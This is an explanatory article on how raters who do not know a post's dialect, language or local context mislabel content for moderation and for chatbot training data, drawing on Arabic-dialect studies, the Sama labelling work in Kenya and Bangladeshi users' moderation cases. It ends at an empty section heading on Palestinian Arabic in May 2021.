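# Annotators judging content from cultures and languages other than their own

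## What raters do, and why they are often far from what they rate

Raters, or annotators, are people who label content, score it or choose between options, usually for pay. Social media companies use raters' decisions to take down posts and to train software that does the same. AI companies use them to filter what a chatbot writes and to steer it towards the answers people prefer. The content comes from almost everywhere, but the raters come from far fewer places, so many of them judge material from a country, language or dialect other than their own.

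An Iraqi, an Egyptian and a Libyan rated some 15,000 YouTube comments in Arabic for a dataset on cyberbullying. All three chose "hate speech" for a comment that mentions Morocco and contains the phrase "you insect". Most of the comment is in dialect. Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024), in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, used a model that scores how far a sentence departs from Modern Standard Arabic, the variety that schools teach and newspapers print. The comment scored 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. The insult itself is standard Arabic, though, and Keleg and colleagues think a rater could guess the label from it without understanding the rest.

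Arabic dialects differ so much that speakers of one do not always understand another. A rater who understands only the insult cannot tell who is being called an insect, or whether the writer is quoting someone else's words to object to them. All three raters may have understood every word, but a reader cannot tell from the labels, because a guess and a careful reading look identical in the data.

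### Labels and preference pairs

A rater labels an item by putting it in a category, such as hate speech or not hate speech. When the rater is a moderator, the label determines whether a post stays up. Other labels are used to train a classifier, a program that sorts new items into the same categories, or to check how often an existing classifier is right.

The best-documented case of annotators' labels being used to build a chatbot began in November 2021, when OpenAI started sending tens of thousands of text snippets to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with offices in Nairobi. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, describes the work based on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four of the workers. About three dozen people worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. They read and labelled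 passages of 100 to well over 1,000 words. The labels were used to train a detector, which OpenAI eventually built into ChatGPT to catch toxic text before it reached the user. OpenAI confirmed this and added that the work also helped remove toxic material from training data.

The rater in this chain never sees the conversation that the label later affects. On a social network, people still apply company policy by hand alongside the software, but chatbots display text as soon as they generate it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that human moderators have no part in the process at that moment. Any human judgement must already be in the system, through the labels among other things.

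Raters improvise some of that judgement. In March 2022 a Sama worker read a story in which one character's consent was ambiguous, and asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply. A rater who gets no answer has to choose the label using their own judgement.

The other product of rating work is the preference pair, which consists of two model answers to one prompt and a record of which one the rater preferred. In Algeria *qar'a* means a bottle of water, but in Tunisia it means a pumpkin (Elswah, 2024, *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*). Suppose a user in Tunis asks a chatbot how long a *qar'a* keeps once opened. One answer recommends wrapping the cut pumpkin and putting it in the fridge, and the other recommends finishing the water within a few days. The rater, a conscientious Algerian who is fluent in Arabic,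 picks the answer about water, although the user was asking about a pumpkin.

The developer then trains a reward model, a second model that only scores answers, on many such records until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The developer uses those scores to train the chatbot. The Algerian's choice is a misreading, meaning a decision the rater would change after learning what the content says, and it counts slightly against the answer the Tunisian user needed.

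One misread pair among thousands will have little effect. But if most of the raters for Arabic come from the same place, they will repeat the same misreading and skew the data in the same direction. Hiring more raters from that place does not average out the error. The error is also harder to find afterwards than a wrong label, because a label records what the rater believed was there, while a choice between two answers does not record the reason. A person checking the data later cannot tell that the rater chose the water answer because of a point of vocabulary.

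### Language, dialect and place

A rater may not know the language of an item, or may know the language but not the dialect. A rater who can read every word may still lack local knowledge, such as who the people in the post are, what happened there last week, or what a phrase has come to mean since then.

Recruiters mostly test for language. Data & Society's *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions*, which draws on interviews with 15 content moderators, describes recruiters checking that candidates speak the language and then asking rather shallow questions, such as whether they follow current affairs in Ethiopia. A candidate can pass and still be unfamiliar with the place or dialect the content comes from. More than 400 million people in 22 countries speak Arabic, and Elswah found that moderators receive posts from any of those countries. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur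 (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, compared Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua and found the same practice, in which moderators from a single country handle the content of a whole region, in dialects they do not speak. The study links this to many moderation errors. Its interviews, focus groups and survey of 562 users are good evidence that the practice exists, but weaker evidence of how many errors follow from it.

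Closeness in one respect says little about the others:

- **Near in language, far in place.** Some moderators get English-language posts from all over the world, Elswah and colleagues report, on the strength of a basic command of English.
- **Near in place, far in language.** A Spanish speaker in the Peruvian Andes may know the politician, the strike and the nickname in a post, and be unable to read it because it is in Quechua. Some users told the same researchers that they posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because nobody seemed to moderate it.
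- **Near in dialect, far in language.** People in the Maghreb often switch between Arabic and French within a sentence. A rater can grow up with the dialect and still miss the French half.

Sometimes the meaning of a post depends little on its words. Users in the Maghreb told Elswah that they post a watermelon emoji to stand for the Palestinian flag. A rater in Oslo who follows the news can understand this without knowing Arabic, while a native speaker who doesn't know the convention would miss it. Misreading a post is more serious during a conflict. For example, "Woyane" means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya, but Eritreans and other Ethiopians may use it for a political party.

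Raters do not always realize that the content they are judging is foreign to them. Abu Farha and Magdy (2022), in *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, asked native Arabic speakers to name the dialect of written sentences, and the Egyptians mislabeled more than half of the text in other dialects as Egyptian. Joan Kinyua, a Kenyan who used to label street scenes for self-driving cars, had assumed that her pictures came from the United States. On her first visit to Berlin, she found the yellow buses and the trams oddly familiar, she told netzpolitik.org in *Versteckte Kosten von KI* ("Hidden costs of AI"). Mistaking the country may be harmless when marking cats and plastic bags on a road, but a rater who does not suspect that a political post is foreign has no reason to look anything up.

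Outside raters, who lack the language variety or the local knowledge, can still be useful. Adult content typically needs no contextual expertise, as Data & Society acknowledges. In six of the 15 Arabic datasets that Keleg and colleagues examined, more than half of the sentences were close enough to the standard variety for speakers of any dialect to label them. The lack of knowledge matters most when material is heavily dialectal or tied to local events.

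### Why the work goes where it goes

Lower wages are the obvious reason raters are often far from what they rate. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the Nairobi project, and the labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2, by Perrigo's account. Sama disputed this, saying that take-home pay was $1.46 to $3.74 and that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. Either way, the workers cost a fraction of what they would in California, whatever the text is about and wherever it comes from.

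The pace matters too. Three workers said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. A thousand words take about four minutes to read. Sama's figure was 70 passages, or nearly eight minutes each, which would leave some time to check an unfamiliar name. Perrigo was investigating pay and psychological harm, and the article doesn't include a measure of how accurate the labels were, so we can't tell from it whether speed or distance made them less accurate. Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early, and in January 2023 announced that it would stop all text work and content moderation.

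Outsourcing concentrates the work in a few firms. Four of them (Teleperformance, Majorel, Sama and Concentrix) dominate moderation in the four languages that Elswah and colleagues studied. A firm with one office for a region will tend to hire near that office, which probably explains much of why moderators from one country review posts from neighbouring countries.

By 2026, more companies stood between developers and raters. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count by SOMO, a Dutch research centre, of almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Some of these firms, such as Sama, employ staff in an office, while others, such as Scale AI's Outlier, run platforms that pay independent contractors per task. Contracts may also pass through subsidiaries in India or the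 Philippines, and Amazon's cloud customers can hire raters through vendors that Amazon recommends. A developer who wants Tunisian raters for Tunisian prompts has to pass that request through every layer, and may never learn whether it reached the people who recruit the raters.

Nairobi remains a hub, but a precarious one. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026) reports that Sama announced 1,108 redundancies there in April 2026 after Meta ended a large contract. One of the workers had earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings a month before tax, about $230, according to Arends. Another, in Diario de León's *La cara oculta de la IA de Meta*, described labelling images, video, text and audio, and said that from 2026 Sama was replacing annual contracts with contracts of one or two months. Raters seem unlikely to learn much about another country on those terms.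 Koebler's *AI Is African Intelligence* (2026) reports that Kenyans still do underpaid AI training and moderation work, and that the Data Labelers Association, whose president is Kinyua, is organising them.

Raters on crowdwork platforms come disproportionately from some places, even though the platforms could in principle reach anyone with an internet connection. Of the 22 people who took part in Abu Farha and Magdy's study through the platform Appen, 11 grew up speaking Egyptian Arabic and one grew up speaking a Gulf dialect. Keleg and colleagues expect speakers of some dialects to be hard to recruit because of conditions in the countries where they live.

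Maghrebi Arabic has around 100 million speakers, and Kiswahili and Tamil have around 80 million each, so speakers are scarce only in the hiring pool. Researchers in these regions have built datasets in specific dialects by enlisting students and friends as raters. Many of these researchers told Elswah and colleagues that technology companies make little use of what they know.

### Agreement and kappa

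The usual way to check ratings is to give the same items to two or more people and compare their answers. For example, two raters might read the same 100 posts and each flag 20 as hateful, with 12 posts flagged by both.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **A does not flag** | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The raters agree on the 12 posts they both flagged and the 72 they both left alone, so agreement is 84%. Part of that is luck. Two people who each flagged 20 posts at random would both flag a given post 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both leave it alone 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Chance alone therefore produces 68% agreement. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room the raters filled:

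kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when raters are looking for something rare. If two raters each flag two posts in 100 as hateful, but never the same ones, they still agree on 96% of the posts. Their kappa is slightly below zero, which is a fairer measure of how well they agree on what is hateful.

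Kappa corrects only for chance agreement. Suppose both raters come from a country where a word is an insult, the posts come from a country where it is harmless, and both raters flag every post that contains it. Their kappa would be 1 even though every flag was wrong. The raters of the comment about Morocco also agreed completely, and Keleg and colleagues warn that such agreement does not make a label accurate, especially when raters rely on a single cue.

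In eight of their 12 comparisons on tasks such as hate speech, sarcasm and sentiment, full agreement among raters fell as sentences became more dialectal. The fall was most consistent for harmless categories, such as "non-offensive" and "not sarcastic". One possible reason, which they say still needs a controlled test, is that a rater has to understand a whole sentence to be sure it is harmless, but only has to recognise one insult to call it offensive. If that is right, outside raters will agree with each other most readily when they judge a sentence harmful.

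Checking whether labels are correct requires a standard independent of the raters. Abu Farha and Magdy had one because the people who wrote the sentences had stated which dialect they were using and whether they meant to be sarcastic.

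## Deciding whose judgement a rating should record

There is rarely an agreed answer to whether a post is "harassment" or "hate speech". The person who wrote it, the person it insults and the company that hosts it may each want a different label, even if they all understand the post. Someone has to decide whose judgement the label should record before anyone can say that an outside rater got it wrong.

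### Four things a label can record

Shahid and Vashistha (2023), in *Decolonizing Content Moderation*, interviewed 19 Bangladeshi users whom Facebook had restricted for breaking its rules. A friend of one user, Zahid (a pseudonym), posted that he couldn't find a status update to attract beautiful girls. Zahid commented, "Who will be attracted to a fat pig like you?" Facebook removed the comment for bullying and harassment and restricted his account for three days. Zahid said that he and his friends always talked this way and that the friend was fine with it.

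Suppose a rater has to label this comment as bullying or not bullying. The correct label depends on what the project wants to know:

| What the label records | Correct label | Who could correct the rater |
|---|---|---|
| What the author meant | Not bullying, since Zahid was teasing | Zahid |
| How the person addressed takes it | Not bullying, if the friend minds as little as Zahid says | The friend |
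| Whether it breaks a written rule (invented: "no insults about a person's body") | Bullying | Whoever wrote the rule |
| What the rater personally thinks | Differs from rater to rater | Nobody, unless the rater misread the comment |

Shahid and Vashistha did not interview the friend, and someone whose friends call him a fat pig in public may mind even if he says he doesn't. The answer can also depend on how the rule is worded. Adding "unless the two are clearly joking" would probably allow the comment again, but the rater would then have to work out whether they were joking.

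Raters struggle to tell what an author meant, even when they resemble the author. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, had 123 social media users in the United States upload 729 of their own posts and choose the emotions each one expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then rated each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. The researchers scored both groups against the authors' answers using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when raters miss an emotion or add one that the author didn't report. The matched raters scored 0.32 and the others 0.28. On average across the emotions, the matched raters found only 29% of what the authors had reported. The AI models in the study, all since superseded, scored 0.40.

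Exact matches are hard with 28 options to choose from. Everyone involved lived in one country, so the experiment doesn't show how a difference in language would affect the results. It does suggest that researchers who need to know what the author meant should ask the author if they can, as some have done for sarcasm datasets.

A project that asks the people affected by a remark has to decide who they are. Another interviewee, Shafiq, said that his grandmother might affectionately tell a parent that their dark-skinned son is "a black diamond". He used this as an example of speech that Western rules on racism would misjudge. The grandmother means it kindly and the parent may be pleased, but the remark is about the child, who may later take it differently. Sometimes a project can ask the people concerned directly. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger,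 Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) mentions a project in which women journalists labelled harassment aimed at them.

### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

Röttger and colleagues divide annotation into two kinds. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, so the labels are a detailed survey of what the raters believe. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply the one view set out in the guidelines, whatever they think of it themselves. A researcher studying how opinions on hate speech vary would choose descriptive annotation, while a platform training software to enforce its policy would choose prescriptive annotation.

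The researchers tested the difference on 200 tweets that had split an earlier set of raters two to one. They divided 60 people in the UK into three groups of 20 and gave all of them the same tweets:

| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
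| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa here is a version for more than two raters. It shows that the 73.9% agreement in that group is only a little higher than the 67% or so that chance alone would produce.

Raters given a short definition (abusive, and aimed at a protected group or its members) agreed no better than raters asked for their feelings, and there was no systematic difference in which tweets divided each group. A developer who sends a two-line definition to an office in another country may therefore believe that the labels record company policy when they mostly record the opinions of the people who work there.

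Detailed guidelines and an instruction to disregard their own feelings made British raters consistent with each other. The experiment doesn't show whether the same guidelines would make raters in Leeds and Nairobi agree, or whether the rule was a good one.

Many projects never choose between the two kinds. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English-language datasets on hate speech and other abuse and found two that did not clearly fit either kind. One of the two gave raters 11 criteria for hate speech, including whether a post "uses a *problematic* hashtag", which leaves each rater to decide what is problematic. If two raters disagree about such a post, one of them may have misapplied the criteria, or they may have different opinions about the hashtag.

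When raters judge what the author meant and how the friend took it, they are estimating facts about other people, not giving their own opinion or applying company policy. Prescriptive guidelines can require this estimate ("choose 'bullying' if the person addressed would feel bullied"), but high agreement among the raters won't show that their estimates are accurate.

Röttger and colleagues say that a descriptive project needs dozens if not hundreds of raters from a population to represent what that population thinks about a post. One study they cite collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but only for 15 posts. Three Bangladeshi raters can give their own views, but those views can't be taken to represent Bangladeshis in general.

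### The argument for local raters

A post can put a woman in South Asia in danger without being sexually explicit or violent. It only has to violate patriarchal codes of honour, as Digital Rights Foundation's *One Size Fits All* (2026) points out. A rater in Dublin who sees a photo of a young woman laughing next to a male classmate (an invented example) would find nothing to flag. Cases like this are the best reason to hire local raters, and the argument runs as follows:

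1. The label records what a text does in the community where it circulates.
2. What the text does there depends on knowledge that members of the community share.
3. Outside raters lack this knowledge.
4. So their labels are less reliable than those of local raters.

Some labels record only whether a text breaks a rule, not what it does in its community. An interviewee called Ehsan had helped to moderate a Facebook group of 90,000 people that offered support in health emergencies. Facebook deleted the group after flagging several requests for blood donors as breaches of privacy because they included contact details. Ehsan asked how donors were supposed to reach anyone without them. Still, a rater in Manila can apply a rule against phone numbers as accurately as one in Dhaka. The Dhaka rater is more likely to notice that the rule is bad for this group, which is a good reason to involve Bangladeshis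 in writing the rules, but the Manila rater's label can be correct even if the rule is bad.

Some of the shared knowledge can be written on a page, though the honour codes would take longer to teach. Another user called an interviewee, Himel, "Malaun", a slur for Bengali Hindus. Himel replied by asking what kind of behaviour it was to curse someone with that word, and Facebook removed the reply as hate speech. A glossary entry and a line about people who quote a slur to object to it would probably have been enough for an outside rater to judge the reply correctly.

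Other knowledge isn't shared by the community. A stranger in Dhaka is no more likely than one in Dublin to know whether Zahid and his friend are close. Some of Shahid and Vashistha's interviewees wanted Facebook to infer friendships from how people interact, or to ask others who had taken part in the conversation. Either would help both local and outside raters. Many of the interviewees also believed that software had made the decisions, so we can't count these removals as mistakes by outside raters.

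How much an outside rater lacks depends on what makes someone an insider. Merton (1972), in *Insiders and Outsiders*, examined the claim, then made by advocates of a "black social science", that members of a group have unique or privileged access to knowledge about it. Tao and Varshney (2021), in *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, distinguish a strong and a weak version of this claim. In the strong version, insiders and outsiders can't reach the same findings even when they study the same problem, while in the weak version they would choose different problems.

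Merton objected that everyone belongs to many groups at once, such as those based on sex, age, class and occupation, so membership of a single group can't determine who has the knowledge. If having it required the right combination of memberships, hardly anyone would qualify. People also move between groups. Tao and Varshney give the example of two researchers, both single mothers, who studied the work mothers do for their children's schooling. They started as insiders, but because schools treated two-parent families as the norm, the researchers included only mothers from such families and so became outsiders to the people they were studying.

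The same problem comes up when a company hires a "local" rater for Zahid's comment. Zahid was 27, male and a researcher. A retired headmistress in Sylhet has the right nationality and language, but she may understand the joke less well than a student in Manchester who insults his own friends every day. In Li and colleagues' experiment, matching raters to authors produced a real but small gain, roughly what we would expect from Merton's objection.

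Merton was writing about scholars, who choose what to study, whereas raters work with categories somebody else has chosen. The weak version of the insider claim therefore seems to apply better to the people who write the guidelines than to raters. Someone from Lahore might think to add a category for posts that endanger a woman's standing in her family. Without that category, a local rater who sees the danger has no label for it.

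### When local raters are part of the dispute

Local people also disagree with each other. One interviewee, Asad, shared a picture of the Quran lying in the lap of a Hindu goddess, with a caption saying that no religion teaches disrespect for another's holy book. When Facebook removed it, he called the decision Islamophobic. Secular interviewees complained that Facebook removed constructive criticism of Islam while leaving up divisive pro-Islamist posts. Iftekhar, an activist, reported militants who threatened to slaughter people like him, and Facebook replied that the content broke no rules. Asad and Iftekhar are both locals, and if a company hired either as a moderator, the other would think it was taking a side.

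Some interviewees suspected that this had already happened. Himel had reported a Bengali poem that incited violence against LGBTQ people, and Facebook left it up. He and others thought conservative moderators were responsible, though they could not see who had made the decision. Ehsan described more direct evidence from a Facebook group for Bangladeshi Canadians. When a Hindu member commented on a post about Muslim men being allowed four wives, the volunteer admins belittled him for commenting as a Hindu and removed him from the group. Shahid and Vashistha also cite earlier findings that platforms recruit local moderators from government agencies and existing power hierarchies. Moderators with those ties are badly placed to judge criticism of the government.

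A local majority may also consider abuse of a minority normal, in good faith. Majority voting then makes the problem worse. If one rater in ten belongs to the minority and three randomly chosen raters label each post, minority raters will outnumber the others on fewer than 3% of posts. The same can happen among moderators during an ethnic conflict.

This is an argument for outside raters, who have less to gain from the result. Merton considered the claim that detachment gives outsiders access to knowledge that insiders lack, and found it as inadequate as the insiders' corresponding claim when it rests on membership of a single group. An outsider has no stake in a quarrel between Bangladeshi Muslims and Hindus, but that detachment is useful only if the outsider knows that "Malaun" is a slur. Merton ended by examining how insiders and outsiders produce knowledge together. For rating, that could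 mean that a local rater explains what a post says, an outside rater applies the rule, and someone from the group under attack can challenge either of them.

### One standard for everyone

Shahid and Vashistha argue that Facebook imposes Western norms on everyone else by applying one set of rules worldwide. Shafiq asked the researchers, "How would you set a standard for the world?" He had seen Facebook remove photographs of atrocities from Bangladesh's war of independence because they showed violence. Facebook also removed another man's pictures of village children swimming without clothes, as they usually do there, because it classed the pictures as child nudity.

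These two cases need different answers. A general exception for historical evidence would protect the war photographs and be just as useful to people documenting wars in other countries. There is good reason to apply the rule against nude pictures of children regardless of local custom, because a picture posted online can reach people far from the village, including some who would misuse it.

The interviewees didn't always want local rules. Some complained that Facebook punished swear words in Bengali but allowed the same words in English. Iftekhar wanted Facebook to treat a death threat as a death threat. Both complaints are about Facebook applying a uniform rule inconsistently. Uneven spending may explain part of this. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) cites a report that Meta spent 87% of its global misinformation budget on the United States, which had 10% of its users.

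A single standard also has practical advantages. An article comparing moderation in four languages, published on the Social Science Research Council's website, criticises the uniform approach but accepts that it is easier in some ways and helps platforms resist government interference. If each country sets its own standard, its government will want a say in it.

Shahid and Vashistha's study is good evidence that Facebook removes posts that make sense in their own setting, and *Think Outside the Data* cites it for that. The study can't show how often this happens, because it relies only on what 19 interviewees reported. Facebook had restricted all of them, all had degrees, and 18 were men.

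A standard can be the same everywhere and still require local knowledge. OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012) is the best-known attempt at this. OHCHR, the UN human rights office, held expert workshops in four regions in 2011, and experts adopted the plan in Rabat the following year. It deals with national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. UN guidance that the Carter Center reproduces lists the six parts of its test:

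- the context
- the speaker
- the speaker's intent
- the content and form of what was said
- how widely it spread
- how likely it was to lead to action against the target group, and how soon

A statement has to meet all six criteria to count as a crime. *Threshold test* (2022), a one-page summary, defines context as the social and political situation at the time of the speech.

Hamid, one of the interviewees, had the comment "Will burn tomorrow" removed for inciting violence. He was replying to a friend who had just finished his exams and asked who wanted to burn effigies of the semester. The comment fails several parts of the Rabat test, because it has no target group or hateful intent and puts only an effigy at risk. A rater who saw just those three words could not have known this.

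The rater's screen doesn't show the information needed to assess most of the six parts. A court can call witnesses to establish who the speaker was and what was happening in the town that week, but the labellers in Nairobi had only a few minutes per passage. The plan's threshold is also deliberately high because it applies to criminal offences, so a post can fall well short of it and still break a platform's rules. Raters can use the plan as a list of facts to ask for. It also covers people who might read the post and act on it, whom the four targets leave out unless a rule mentions them.

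### Choosing a target

The decision belongs at the start, before anyone recruits raters:

1. **Start from the use.** To enforce a policy, record whether the post breaks a rule, which is also the advice in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023). To study opinion, record what raters think. To protect people from harassment, record how they take it, and to detect sarcasm or distress, record what the author meant.
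2. **Write the label out as a sentence that could be false**, such as "the person addressed would feel bullied by this", and name the person or document that could show it to be false. If there isn't one, the project is collecting opinions and should say so.
3. **List what a rater needs to know.** Put it on the screen if it is in the thread, and in the guidelines if it fits on a page. Hire local raters for the rest, and specify what "local" means for this content, since nationality may not be enough.
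4. **Check who has a stake.** If the likely raters belong to one side of a dispute, add raters from the group the posts describe and some from outside, and keep each group's labels separate instead of taking a majority vote.
5. **Have raters record their grounds.** *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters note which guideline they relied on for each item, along with the label. For Zahid's comment, a reviewer could then see whether the rater had applied the ban on insults about a person's body and overlooked an exception for jokes.

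## Matching raters to languages and dialects

*Zamel* is a common slur in Morocco, but in Yemen it refers to a kind of singing that has become popular during the war. Moroccan and Yemeni applicants can both truthfully list Arabic as their language, but a Moroccan rater may mistake Yemeni posts about this music for abuse and delete them.

### Why "speaks Arabic" is too coarse

A phrase can change meaning from one Arabic dialect to another. In *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic*, Bergman and Diab (2022) give the example of *yatik al-afya*, which means "may you have good health" in Levantine Arabic, the dialect group of Syria and its neighbours, but "go to hell" in Morocco. They think Moroccans and Egyptians understand each other about as well as speakers of Spanish and Romanian do.

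Many ready-made Arabic proficiency tests cover only Standard Arabic, which people don't chat in and which Bergman and Diab compare to Shakespearean English. In their sample of Facebook posts from ten countries, most of the content from each country was in the local dialect. A candidate can therefore get full marks on a test that contains nothing like the posts they will have to judge.

Linguists commonly sort Arabic dialects into six groups: Egyptian, Gulf, Iraqi, Levantine, Maghrebi and Yemeni. Hiring raters by group is better than hiring "Arabic speakers", but the groups can still be too broad. Moroccan, Algerian and Tunisian are all Maghrebi, yet Moroccans and Tunisians often can't understand Algerian because Algerians have coined so many words from their own political history.

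Requiring only that raters speak English has the same weakness. In African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "I saw him yesterday". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) ran both sentences through Perspective, a toxicity detector that a Google sister company had trained on labels from crowdworkers, who presumably all spoke English. The first sentence scored 95% for toxicity and the second 6%.

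### Do raters do better on their own dialect?

Bergman and Diab compared two sets of labels for Facebook posts from ten Arab countries, about 3,000 from each country. Raters living in Morocco had marked each post as hateful or harmless. Native speakers with verified knowledge of a country then labelled that country's posts again. If we treat the second set as correct, the Morocco-based raters were most accurate on Moroccan posts, at 87%. They were also more lenient towards Moroccan posts than towards posts from any other country except Saudi Arabia.

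Bergman and Diab raise two possible explanations for the Moroccan raters' leniency toward Moroccan posts. The raters may have understood the jokes and idioms that made a post harmless, or they may have given fellow Moroccans the benefit of the doubt. The accuracy figure can't distinguish between these explanations, because the Moroccan experts may have been generous to fellow Moroccans too. Sending Syrian posts to Syrian raters would fix many of the errors if the Moroccan raters were misreading foreign posts, but if they were favouring their own side, it would mostly replace Moroccan strictness with Syrian leniency.

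Abu Farha and Magdy avoided this problem because the writers of their 1,400 sentences had said which ones were sarcastic. Each sentence received labels from five of the 22 raters. The table gives each group's F1 scores for spotting sarcasm, with the score for its own dialect in bold.

| Raters | Egyptian text | Levantine text | Gulf text | Maghrebi text | Standard Arabic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
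| 11 Egyptian | **0.60** | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| 6 Levantine | 0.64 | **0.41** | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| 1 Gulf | 0.61 | 0.41 | **0.40** | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 4 Maghrebi | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.22 | **0.74** | 0.31 |

Abu Farha and Magdy conclude that raters generally did best on their own dialect or on Egyptian, the main dialect of Arabic-language media. They recommend hiring native speakers. Three of the four rater groups fit the conclusion, but Levantine raters did best on Maghrebi.

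The columns are more useful to a recruiter because they show which raters read a given dialect best. Native speakers have much less of an advantage in that comparison. All four groups scored within 0.04 of each other on Levantine sentences. On Gulf sentences, the Gulf speaker scored well above the Egyptian and Maghrebi raters but just below the Levantine raters.

Comparing scores along a row is also risky because sarcasm was far more common in some dialect sets than in others. The people who wrote the sentences had marked 21 of the 54 Maghrebi ones as sarcastic, but only 10 of the 176 Gulf Arabic ones. A rater who called every sentence sarcastic without reading them would score about 0.56 on the Maghrebi set and 0.11 on the Gulf set. So the high scores on Maghrebi don't show that the raters found it easy to understand.

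Some of the numbers are based on very little data. One person supplied all the data in the Gulf row. The Levantine raters' 0.74 on Maghrebi comes from 102 ratings, all by people who had said they didn't know the dialect. Maghrebi raters did worse on Levantine sentences if they claimed to know Levantine (0.29) than if they didn't (0.41). Abu Farha and Magdy suspect that some raters were guessing, or that they knew more than they admitted.

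Recognising the dialect was a better sign of understanding than claiming to know it. Levantine raters scored 0.70 on the Egyptian sentences they correctly identified as Egyptian and 0.46 on the rest. The pattern held for most pairings of raters and dialects. The experiment supports matching raters to dialects, but more weakly than the paper's recommendation suggests.

### Agreement without understanding

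Keleg and colleagues found that raters usually agree less on more dialectal sentences. This finding rests on far more text, but it is harder to interpret. The datasets' creators had assigned sentences to raters at random, regardless of dialect, so many raters were probably reading dialects they didn't know well. But Keleg and colleagues had no record of which dialects each rater spoke, so they couldn't check whether raters unfamiliar with a dialect caused the disagreements. Dialect also has no standard spelling, and some of it may be hard to read even for people who grew up with it.

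Raters can agree on a label without understanding the text, because they may all be reacting to the one familiar insult they recognise, such as "you insect" in the comment about Morocco. Other cues can divide them. Keleg and colleagues reprint a strongly dialectal tweet that ends in a long written laugh. Two raters labelled it positive and the third labelled it negative. A project that sends native speakers only the disputed sentences would send them this tweet but not the comment about Morocco, so it has to decide which raters read which texts before labelling starts.

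### Routing posts by dialect

Earlier researchers, including Abu Farha and Magdy, had advised identifying the dialect of every sentence and sending it to someone who speaks it. Keleg and colleagues propose doing this only where it matters:

1. Score each post for its distance from Standard Arabic.
2. Give the low-scoring posts to any Arabic speaker.
3. Run software that identifies dialects on the high-scoring posts.
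4. Send each of those posts to a native speaker of the dialect the software names.

The scoring comes first because a strongly dialectal sentence gives more clues to its origin than one close to the standard, which could have come from almost anywhere. In the three datasets where raters had to name the dialect, they agreed more often on strongly dialectal sentences than on mildly dialectal ones. The strongly dialectal sentences should also be easier for software to identify.

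In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, 4,000 are strongly dialectal, with 800 in each of five dialects. If a company assigns the posts at random to a pool with equal numbers of speakers of each dialect, each dialectal post has a one in five chance of reaching a rater who speaks its dialect, so about 3,200 of the 4,000 go to the wrong raters. If the company instead assigns them using a dialect identifier that is right 85% of the time, about 600 go to the wrong raters.

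The total number of posts mismatched under random assignment doesn't depend on an even mix of raters. If half the pool were Egyptian and the other four groups had an eighth each, 400 Egyptian posts and 700 from each of the other dialects would go to raters from a different group, which is still 3,200. But an Egyptian user's post would be much more likely to reach someone who understood it.

The identifier may not reach 85% accuracy. *NADI 2024* (Abdul-Mageed, Keleg and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which software had to list every country whose dialect a sentence could belong to, and the best system had an F1 of only 0.51. Telling five regions apart should be easier than distinguishing countries, especially if the company has already set aside the posts close to Standard Arabic. Even an identifier that was right only half the time would misroute 2,000 posts instead of 3,200.

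Some of the errors may not matter. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues cite an analysis of an earlier system in which about 66% of the apparent mistakes weren't true errors, because the sentence was also possible in the dialect the system chose. Raters from Algeria, Palestine and Yemen, for example, all said that someone from their own country could have written a tweet that came from the United Arab Emirates. If the same share applied to the company's 600 misrouted posts, only about 200 would go to someone whose dialect they didn't fit. But a sentence can be possible in two dialects and mean different things in each, as with *zamel*, and then the software wouldn't flag a problem and the rater wouldn't notice one.

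The company should also measure accuracy for each dialect, because the overall figure of 85% doesn't show where the errors are. If all 600 errors were in Maghrebi posts, three quarters of those posts would still go to the wrong raters, hardly better than the 80% under random assignment.

A user's location is a poor guide to the dialect of their posts. Bergman and Diab used internet addresses to collect posts from Saudi Arabia, and experts judged that 74% of the Arabic ones weren't Saudi, possibly because many people have moved there from elsewhere. Bergman and Diab recommend letting raters send back posts outside their expertise. This helps only if raters notice that a post is in another dialect, and the Egyptian raters in Abu Farha and Magdy's study often didn't.

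### Palestinian Arabic in May 2021

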